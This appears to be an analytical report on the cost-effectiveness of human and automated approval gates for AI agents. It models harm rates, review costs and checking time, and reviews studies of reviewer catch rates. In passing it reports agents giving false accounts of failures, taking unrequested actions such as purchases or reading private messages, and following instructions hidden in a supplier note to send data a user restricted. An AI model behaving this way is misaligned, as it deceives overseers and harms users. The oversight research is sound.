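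An organization's own logs are a better source for p because they include the harmless actions. Suppose an agent proposed 12,000 changes to customer accounts over three months, and reviewers rejected 360. An engineer checks the rejections and finds that seven would have caused serious harm. Three other harmful changes went through and caused losses. Two more were near misses that went through but caused no damage by luck, such as a refund to a closed account that the bank sent back. That makes 12 harmful proposals in 12,000, so the estimate of p is 1 in 1,000.

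If the organization counted only the three losses, p would be 1 in 4,000, and the break-even catch rate in the running example would rise from 11.5% to 46%. It might then drop an effective review because the estimate left out the losses the review had prevented. Counting all 360 rejections as harmful would be a worse mistake in the other direction, raising p about thirtyfold.

The organization should count actions blocked by a permission rule separately. If the rule stays in place, those actions will never reach a reviewer, so they should not be part of p for the approval gate. They do show what the agent would try with broader access, so the organization should examine them before granting it.

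Logs miss harm that nobody notices. Where Zhong and colleagues could determine how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of reports and gave a false account in 11%. The count should therefore come from the affected systems' records, not the agent's summaries. Someone should also check a random sample of completed actions for hidden damage. A new agent has no log, but an organization can let it propose actions for a few weeks without carrying them out and have an expert judge the proposals.

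More elaborate predictions of risk may not add much. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored 5,000 recorded coding runs on features such as irreversibility and how much an action could affect. Given one dangerous run and one safe one, the score would rank the dangerous run higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simpler model based only on which tools the agent used would do so about 66% of the time. Grouping actions by type is therefore a reasonable place to start, but p will still vary a lot within each group.

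### When one rare event dominates the average

L is an average, and a few very expensive mistakes can account for most of it. Suppose that out of 100 harmful actions, 99 cost $2,000 each and one costs $1.8 million. The average is about $20,000, as in the running example, although no single loss is close to that figure.

An organization that has seen 20 of these harmful actions has an 82% chance of never having seen the expensive one. It would then estimate an average loss of $2,000 and a break-even catch rate of 115%, and conclude that even a perfect reviewer would cost more than they saved, when the true break-even rate is 11.5%.

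The solution is to estimate the rare event separately and add it to the ordinary losses:

**p·L = (rate of ordinary harm × ordinary loss) + (rate of rare harm × rare loss)**

An organization can estimate ordinary losses from its logs. To estimate the size of a rare loss, it can use its list of what the agent's credentials permit and identify what the worst plausible action would destroy. The rate of rare harm is harder to estimate because there may be no past cases. It helps to calculate instead how likely the harm would have to be for review to be worth its cost.

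With a catch rate of 13.6%, a $2.30 review pays for itself if the expected loss is at least $16.91 per action. Ordinary harm contributes $1.98 of that, so the rare event, in which the agent destroys the customer database, has to contribute at least $14.93. At $1.8 million per event, it would have to happen at least once in about 120,000 actions, or once in ten years if the agent takes 1,000 such actions a month. A manager who can't estimate this frequency directly can probably still judge whether once in ten years sounds too high or too low.

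This assumes that the reviewer catches both kinds of harm equally well. If an order to delete the whole database is easier to spot than an ordinary mistake, each part of the sum needs its own catch rate.

Future losses can exceed the worst one so far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most severe AI incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. Not all of these examples involve agents, and a handful of cases is weak evidence for a trend. Still, an agent with wider permissions can do more damage, so an organization should redo its estimate of rare, severe losses whenever it grants an agent new permissions.

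### Insurance as an outside check

Insurance prices, which normally reflect expected losses, are currently not much help as a check on p × L. Claims Journal reports that insurers have little claims history for losses caused by AI, which makes the risk hard to price. Trout and colleagues write that most of the risk from AI agents falls under existing policies that do not mention it or charge for it. Trout's employer sells insurance for AI agents and so has an interest in promoting separate cover, but Joerg Proeve, a consultant with a different view of the market, describes much the same situation. Proeve's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". Technology companies can add AI cover to a standard policy, but insurers base the price on factors such as revenue, headcount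 and past claims, without assessing the AI. The premium therefore cannot be used to estimate how often an agent makes a harmful proposal.

*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, from Insurance Business, cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. A figure like this is almost no help in estimating p, because an insurance professional may have hundreds of clients, and each client may take millions of actions.

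Even a good industry average might mislead a particular firm. Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 agent tasks for customers with different amounts at stake. Charging every customer the same price for the same AI product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, and customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000. Adjusting the price for the customer and the agent's actions reduced the average error to $569. The dollar amounts are not forecasts, because no claims histories for agents were available and the researchers set the losses using their own rules, but real firms also differ in how much they have at stake.

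An insurance quote for one specific agent would be more useful. The premium will be higher than the expected claims, because an insurer has to cover its own costs and hold money back for very bad years. In the pricing formula from Xu and colleagues, the premium is the expected loss plus a margin, plus a charge based on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. To compare a quote with its own estimate, a firm has to subtract those extras and add back the losses the policy would not pay, such as anything below the deductible or above the limit.

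Suppose an insurer quotes an annual premium of $30,000 for a policy covering 60,000 actions a year, and expects to pay out 60% of the premium in claims. The expected insured loss is $18,000 a year, or $0.30 per action. If the firm's own estimate is $20 per action, the firm expects to lose $1.2 million a year. Either the policy excludes most of that loss or one of the two estimates is badly wrong, and the firm should find out which before deciding how much to spend on review.

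## Adding up what a review costs and how long it should take

In the running example, a review costs $2.00, which covers one minute of reading and a short delay. That is realistic if reviewing is the reviewer's only job and they already understand the agent's task. A review by an engineer who has to stop their own work can cost several times as much. The table shows one such approval, with invented times.

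| Part of the cost | Estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | 1 minute at $90 an hour | $1.50 |
| Gathering context | 2 minutes | $3.00 |
| Interruption of other work | 5 minutes lost | $7.50 |
| Idle time of the agent and anything waiting on it | A short delay | $0.50 |
| Wrongful rejections | 3% of harmless actions at $10 | $0.30 |
| Total | | $12.80 |

The expected loss is still $20 per action, so the break-even catch rate rises from 11.5% to 64%. Reading faster would save little, because reading accounts for only $1.50 of the total. Putting the context in the request could save up to $3.00, and handling ten requests in one sitting would cut the interruption cost to $0.75 per request. With both changes, the total falls to $3.05 and the break-even catch rate to about 15%.

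### Context and interruptions

To judge a proposed action, a reviewer may have to find out why the agent wants to take it, which system it affects and whether there is a backup. Programmers who review each other's code face a similar task. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) found that they worked on understanding the reason for a change and its context during roughly the first half of a review. Reviewers who were interrupted started over in a third of cases, even after reading some of the code.

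The time an interruption wastes is harder to estimate. A popular figure is 23 minutes and 15 seconds, which *EditFlow* (2026), a paper on software that recommends code edits, calls a "recovery tax" on developers. The same figure appears in *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008), a set of slides on how office workers divide their time. Mark's team observed 36 people and found that they took that long on average to return to interrupted work. But they worked on about two other projects in between, so much of that time was useful. Counting all of it would add about $35 to the cost of an approval, which is more than the $20 expected loss, so no review in the running example would be worth its cost.

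Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. After an email alert, people took about 9.5 minutes to return to any of the programs they had left. Those who had answered the alert at once then took another 16.5 minutes, on average, to get back to where they had been. For instant messages, the two periods were about 8 and 11 minutes. These times varied greatly and include other emails and tasks that people picked up along the way. The study attributed any switch within 15 seconds of an alert to that alert, so some of the switches would probably have happened anyway.

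Laboratory experiments measure recovery separately from the other work. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes one at Cardiff University, in which people did a seven-step computer task. Even a five-second interruption made them slower at the next step. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports that people took longer to resume a task after longer or more demanding interruptions. So reviewers probably need more time to recover from a request to approve a complicated shell command than from one to approve a calendar entry.

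Some evidence also suggests that people make up the lost time. In an experiment reported in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality, but reported more stress, frustration and effort. Mark's slides describe an email experiment with the same pattern, and add that people wrote less when they expected interruptions. Working this way for an hour is not the same as doing it all day, so the result is a weak reason to leave interruptions out of the cost of a review.

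The five minutes in the table is therefore a guess, and an organization would do better to measure its own. It could compare how much other work people finish on days with and without approvals. It can also reduce the time lost to interruptions. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people returned sooner to windows that stayed mostly visible, which suggests that an approval request should not cover the window the reviewer was working in.

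When the reviewer is also the person using the agent, waiting for a request can be as disruptive as answering it. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at one technology company who use agents daily and could not predict how long a run would take. Ten often stayed to watch for mistakes, which tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven reported switching to other work, which could absorb them for longer than they intended. One regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it, and a pending approval could easily go unnoticed in the same way. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common these problems are.

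### When a four-minute wait matters

Kovrr points out that an approval takes the reviewer's time and also leaves every later step idle. Its example is a four-minute review in a workflow that would otherwise finish in nine seconds. The table also includes two durations that Anthropic measured in Claude Code. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, and at the peak in early 2026, one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes.

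| Work | Without approval | With a four-minute approval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated workflow | 9 seconds | 4 minutes 9 seconds | 28 times as long |
| Typical Claude Code turn | 45 seconds | 4 minutes 45 seconds | 6 times as long |
| Very long Claude Code turn | 45 minutes | 49 minutes | 9% longer |
| Overnight batch | 8 hours | 8 hours 4 minutes | 0.8% longer |

Very long turns are rare in other data too. *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers real users' sessions with coding agents from January to September 2026, reports a length of 55 minutes for the same one-in-1,000 turn. Most interactive work is so short that a four-minute approval would take up most of the total time.

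Whether the delay matters depends on who or what is waiting. If the overnight batch finishes at 5 a.m. and nobody needs the results until 8, four extra minutes don't matter. But if a request arrives at 2 a.m. while the reviewer is asleep and gets an answer at 8, the job is delayed by six hours, even if the review itself took four minutes. The organization could have the agent prepare all its irreversible actions overnight and leave them for someone to approve in the morning. During the day, a request may also have to wait behind others.

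A short wait can be expensive if the agent has locked something that other programs need. Suppose it locks a company's order database before requesting approval to change it, and customers can't place orders until someone answers. At the $1,500 an hour of lost profit in the earlier downtime example, a four-minute wait costs $100, five times the expected loss from the action. The software should release the lock before it requests approval, then check that the data hasn't changed before it carries out the approved action.

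The agent's idle time costs less. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) studied agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs them on Amazon's computers. The service does not charge for processor time while an agent waits, but it reserves a separate virtual machine for each conversation and limits how many a customer can hold at once. Customer-service conversations in the study lasted 33 seconds on average. Adding a four-minute approval to each would reserve every machine for about eight times as long, so the same volume of conversations would need about eight times as many machines. By default, the service releases a machine after 15 idle minutes, so the software should save the agent's progress in case the reviewer takes longer.

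A slow approval can also make the model cost more to run. Agents send the model their whole history at every step, and the provider keeps a processed copy, called a cache, for a short time. Reading from the cache costs about a tenth as much as processing the history again. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4,300 coding sessions and found that people often took longer to read, think and type than the cache lasted. The median step reused about 119,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, processing them again costs about $0.60, instead of the $0.06 it costs to read them from the cache. The extra $0.54 would roughly double the cost of delay in the running example, but it is small compared with the cost of a five-minute interruption.

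### How long a reviewer should look

So far the time a reviewer spends on a request has been fixed. A longer look costs more and catches more, and *Counting the Bandages* has a model for finding the best balance. It assumes that a fault, if there is one, takes κ minutes to find on average, and that a reviewer who has not found it yet is always equally likely to find it in the next minute. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then:

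**d(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)**

The formula comes from a 1946 US Navy report on search. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 18% of faults in one minute, 63% in five and 86% in ten. The second five minutes therefore add much less than the first.

The model measures every cost in minutes of work. An error that slips through costs L minutes, and one that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. With p as the share of proposals that contain an error, the expected total is:

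**T(V) = V + p·R·(1 − exp(−V/κ)) + p·L·exp(−V/κ)**

One more minute of checking adds a minute to the first term. It also saves about p·(L − R)/κ × exp(−V/κ) minutes by catching more errors. The saving shrinks as the reviewer goes on, and the best time to stop is when it has fallen to one minute. Solving for V gives:

**V\* = κ·ln(p/p†), where p† = κ/(L − R)**

If the error rate is below p†, even starting a check takes more time than it saves, so the reviewer should not check. *Counting the Bandages* works through a case where κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and L is 600 minutes (ten hours). Then p† is 5 ÷ 590, about 0.85%. The table applies the formulas to several error rates.

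| Error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Proposals with an error that slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |

The last column shows that, as long as the error rate is above p†, a more accurate agent saves checking time but does not reduce the errors that slip through. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer spends 11.5 fewer minutes checking and misses as many errors as before. The organization can reduce those missed errors by making faults easier to find. If showing the exact command and its target halved κ to 2.5 minutes, p† and the share of errors that get through would also halve.

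We can apply the same formulas to the running example. At $90 an hour, a $20,000 loss equals the cost of 13,333 minutes of the reviewer's time. If κ is 5 and R is 10, p† is about 1 in 2,700. The agent's rate of harmful actions is higher, at 1 in 1,000, so checking is worthwhile. The best check lasts 4.9 minutes, catches 62% of harmful actions, and saves $5.13 per action after subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time.

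That gain leaves out fixed costs, which don't depend on how long the reviewer looks. In the opening table, the interruption, the delay and the wrongful rejections come to $8.30, which turns the gain into a loss of about $3.20. If ten requests share one interruption, these costs fall to $1.55 per request and each review gains about $3.60. Fixed costs don't change the best length of a check, but they can determine whether it is worth starting.

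### Trusting the agent too much or too little

A reviewer who believes the agent is more reliable than it is will stop looking too early. In the model, believing that the error rate is m times lower than it really is wastes this many minutes per proposal:

**κ·(m − 1 − ln m)**

Suppose the true error rate is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%. They save about 12 minutes of checking and repairs per proposal but let through ten times as many errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who instead overestimates the rate tenfold checks for too long but loses only seven minutes. *Counting the Bandages* concludes that it is better to err on the side of distrust.

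That advice depends on the error rate being well above p†. At a true rate of 2%, a reviewer who believes it is 0.2% does not check at all and loses only 2.5 minutes, because even the best check would not have gained much. A reviewer who believes it is 20% still loses seven minutes. When the estimate is off by a factor of ten, trusting too much loses more time than excessive caution only if the true rate is more than about 3.7 times p†, or 3.1% in this case. In the running example the rate is only 2.7 times p†, so excessive caution would lose more time.

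Both results also depend on strong assumptions. Each proposal contains at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and there are no false alarms. The reviewer cares only about the average total cost and knows κ, L and R. For the result about undetected errors, the reviewer must also know the true error rate. The reviewer decides in advance how long to look and does not stop at the first problem. At an approval gate, people usually do stop there, since one serious problem is enough to reject the action. If the reviewer stops at the first problem, the share of proposals with an undetected error is 0.84% at an error rate of 2% and 0.60% at 30%, so slightly more errors get through when the agent is more accurate.

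The search formula is also doubtful for short requests. Someone who has read every word of a one-line command gains nothing by reading it again, but may need to look up what the command would affect. The exact formulas fail under other patterns of search, but the general prediction still holds that a reviewer who trusts the agent more will spend the same time or less checking and will miss at least as many errors.

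### An experiment with AI reviewers

*Counting the Bandages* tested parts of the model in the 540 Claude Code sessions mentioned earlier. In most of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. The figures came from company filings made after the models' training data had been collected, so the reviewer could not remember them. Some drafts contained one deliberate error, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure in a brief.

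One part of the experiment fixed the number of lookups and used 25 faulty drafts at each level. The table compares the share of errors the reviewer caught with the share predicted by the search formula, using the paper's fitted κ of 3.1 lookups.

| Lookups | Errors caught | Search formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 62% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% |

The early lookups were worth more than the later ones, as the model predicts, but the curve fits only slightly better than a straight line. The reviewer's first lookup landed on the faulty line 32% of the time, about twice as often as a random choice would. The reviewer could also complete its search, unlike the one in the model. When it knew that the error rate was 10% or more, it checked every line and missed nothing, so the predicted floor of about 0.85% on missed errors did not appear.

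Another part tested how a false error rate affects review. The true rate in 40 drafts was 30%, and the reviewer received either that rate or a false one of 3%. With the true rate, it always checked something and no errors got through. With the false rate, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 sessions, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes later.

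A warning to treat the reliability figure as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 sessions with the warning, the reviewer called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer corrected the mistake whenever it looked at a line that exposed it, and all 16 missed errors in this part of the experiment came from sessions where it never looked at such a line. Leaving out an unproven reliability figure is therefore probably safer for an automated reviewer than including it with a warning.

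The experiment tested one AI model, not people. The model's instructions included the costs of checking and of mistakes, and the errors were planted. The reviewer found 89% of figures copied from another company, which left a visible duplicate in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. A person at an approval gate rarely knows the error rate or the cost of a mistake, and may look at the right line without noticing what is wrong with it.

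## How often reviewers catch a harmful action

An approval log does not record what the reviewer missed, so researchers usually measure the catch rate by planting harmful requests and counting how many of them reviewers stop. In studies of AI agents, catch rates range from about 5% to 76%. The break-even rate in the running example, 11.5%, is near the bottom of that range.

### Dangerous commands in a coding session

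The 13.6% and 5% in the running example come from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

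The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions, stopped 937, or 89%. With this many testers, chance probably shifted their rate by no more than about two percentage points.

The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the automated reviewer alone. Testers caught 13.6% of harmful commands overall but only about 5% of the 116 that the automated reviewer missed, so an organization that adds a human reviewer after an automated one should not assume that the person will catch 13.6% of what remains.

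Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, some of the difference reflects that habit rather than fatigue. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

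The testers were not working on their own projects, so a developer with real data at risk might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which many harmful requests are not, so developers might also do worse in practice. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the results to explain why the automated reviewer was becoming the default. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated reviewer wrongly rejected harmless commands in the experiment.

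Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for sessions with the automated reviewer was 2.4%. These users were doing their own work, so testers' indifference probably doesn't fully explain the low catch rate. But users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and the flagged sessions are not a representative sample.

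Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of the users who reject a plan probably just want a different approach, but the gap suggests that users read plans more carefully than commands.

### What the request shows

Some harmful actions look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

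In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but summarized the combined effect of the steps in one statement, linked to the events that supported it.

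| Display | Harmful requests approved | Catch rate | Harmless requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organizing that information is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as task length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organizing it cut harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether or not the information was organized.

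The consequence statements in this experiment were always correct, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them missed or could not assess about 11% of violations. A reviewer who trusts an incomplete statement might do worse than one who reads the log.

In the running example, replacing the short description with the organized display would cost $0.42 in extra reviewer time and $0.58 in additional wrongful rejections. To cover that $1.00, the display would have to raise the catch rate by about five percentage points. In the experiment the rate rose by 31 points, so the display would still be worth its cost if most of that gain disappeared in ordinary work.

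A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They mostly checked finished answers, which takes longer than approving one action.

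In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and could consult its ordinary record of steps. One task asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer.

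The second study tested three ways of summarizing the agent's work. People recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. But the tasks were different for each type of summary, which may account for part of the difference in these rates.

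The third study compared the ordinary record with a new display built around the requirements and assumptions. Half the answers people reviewed were wrong. Those who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary record, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

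The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. Accuracy rose only because people rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. A company that judged the new display by accuracy or by its users' confidence would wrongly conclude that it helped people catch more errors.

### Asking every time or setting rules in advance

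Another way to help reviewers is to ask them less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of doing this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions on a day of email and travel. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

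| Design | Approval requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer decides which actions the person sees | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setup |

The 53.9% is another human catch rate, because the automated reviewer could only allow an action or refer it to the person. It referred all seven unrequested actions to every participant, and the participants approved 142 of the 308 requests.

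Participants who set rules had to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rule-setting design, a person had explicitly approved 133.

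Yan's results do not show why these participants approved so much, because each person's rules determined which requests they saw, and people who joined late in recruitment all went into the group that set rules. The difference from approving every action, about 20 percentage points after adjustment, is statistically reliable, but the difference from automated review is not after correction for multiple comparisons.

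An unrequested action is also not necessarily harmful. Among people asked to approve or block every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have been glad of the call. They blocked 68% of the other unrequested actions. They stopped the permanent deletion of an old timesheet 65% of the time and a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time. They took only about eight seconds per decision, so people can sometimes make reasonable choices quickly when the request is in plain language.

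### Adding a second approver

A second reviewer, added to catch what the first misses, can also miss serious errors. Banks have long used this safeguard, and it failed badly at Citibank in August 2020. According to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022), the bank meant to send a $7.8 million interest payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead paid off the company's entire $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023.

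One person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. According to the trial court's 2021 opinion, the bank's software required them to fill in three fields to keep the loan principal inside the bank, but all three believed that one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but did not show how much. The warning looked normal because the interest payment was supposed to leave the bank.

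Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). The trial court let those lenders keep the money, and Citibank won its appeal in September 2022. The case shows that several approvers can share one misunderstanding. It does not provide a catch rate, because nobody reports how many mistaken payments the same procedure stopped.

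Hospitals provide better data. Many require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In a study described in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), researchers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check nearly 70% of these doses independently, without information from the first nurse. Only 1% of the checks were independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information during the check, which can lead the second nurse to expect the first nurse's answer.

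The researchers found no association between required double-checks and fewer or less severe errors. There were about 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses did the check and 71 when they skipped it. Nurses rarely skipped it, so the group without a check was small and may have differed in other ways. Where the check was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors, 29 per 100 compared with 37, possibly because people check more carefully when they have their own doubts.

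Other observations suggest that a reviewer may complete a check without looking closely. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have caught 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the step that contained the error and did not recognize it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review of research, also warns that a record of a completed check does not show that the check was independent or attentive.

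*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, ten of them observational and many of uneven quality. Westbrook also cites a 2024 study of a children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. This is fairly good evidence that the requirement had little effect there, although a study of this size could miss a small rise in the rarest and most serious errors.

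Making two reviewers check independently helps somewhat. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomized trial by Westbrook's team, 82 nurses prepared medicines in a simulation with planted errors. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs working independently caught 77.7%. If the second nurse had also caught 66.3% of the errors the first one missed, the pairs would have caught 89%.

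| Nurses | One nurse | Two nurses | Two nurses, if each caught as much as one alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

The less experienced nurses caught considerably more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. The researchers attribute this to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. According to Westbrook's article, nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. That figure must refer to each nurse's own performance, because the pairs as a whole caught more errors than nurses working alone.

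The double-check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. For an approval gate, the cost of the second review should be compared with the additional catches, not with all the catches the pair makes. If a second reviewer took five minutes at $90 an hour and raised the catch rate by 11.4 percentage points, the extra review would cost $7.50 and save $2.28 in the running example. It would break even at an expected loss of about $66 per action. A second approver therefore makes sense for changes to a supplier's bank details, where the expected loss was $150, but not for most routine requests.

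### Approval from outside the team

Software companies have tried a different arrangement, requiring a committee or senior manager to approve changes to live systems. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019), from Google Cloud's software delivery research program DORA, found that approval by people outside the team slowed the work. The report draws on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* adds that the research found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower share of failed changes.

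DORA suggests that people far from a change may not understand its implications. Slow approval also encourages teams to combine many changes into one large release, which is riskier. Operators could create a similar risk if they responded to slow review by bundling an agent's actions into long scripts.

The evidence is weaker than the number of respondents suggests. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that the research relies on people's descriptions of their own workplaces, such as whether an external body must approve production changes. DORA also observes that organizations often add approvals after they have had problems. Unstable systems would then have more approvals, which could hide the benefit of approval. Also, teams can often reverse a bad software change quickly, so a failure may do less harm than an irreversible action would.

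DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch problems early. For an agent that changes an order database, this is a reason to send the request to someone who works with that database rather than to a more senior manager.

### Why no single catch rate fits every workplace

The experiments with planted errors differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

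| Study | Reviewers | Harmful or wrong items | Time per item | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid software testers | One request per session | Not reported | 13.6%, or about 5% after 50 requests |
| Hossain and colleagues | Unpaid volunteers | 50% | 16 to 39 seconds | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |
| Yan, approving every action | Paid participants outside the software industry | 39% | About 8 seconds | 60% |
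| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Technology employees | 50% | Just under 4 minutes | 54% |
| *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, one nurse | Hospital nurses | 55 planted errors per 100 doses | Not comparable | 66% |

Reviewers caught harmful actions at by far the lowest rate in the only study where harmful requests were rare, as one would expect if they had learned that requests are nearly always safe. But this study also differed from the others in its long sessions and the technical knowledge its task required, and none of the five studies varied only the share of harmful requests.

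The catch rates seen in laboratories are also hard to sustain when harm is rare, because reviewers reject many harmless requests too. With the organized display from Hossain and colleagues, people rejected 14.2% of harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, they would block about 142 harmless requests and have a 76% chance of stopping the harmful one. Few workplaces would tolerate that many wrongful rejections. Claude Code users reject only 3% of all requests.

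Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people tell two kinds of things apart, gives a rough idea of what happens when reviewers become less willing to reject. It assumes that a reviewer rejects any request that seems suspicious enough, and that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for harmful and harmless requests. If the reviewer's ability stays the same, then:

**z(d) − z(f) = constant**

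Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For the organized display, the constant is about 1.77. If reviewers became reluctant enough to reject actions that f fell from 14.2% to 3%, their catch rate would fall from 76% to about 46%. With the short description, it would fall from 45% to about 27%. Anthropic's testers did worse than either, so caution about rejecting probably explains only part of their low rate.

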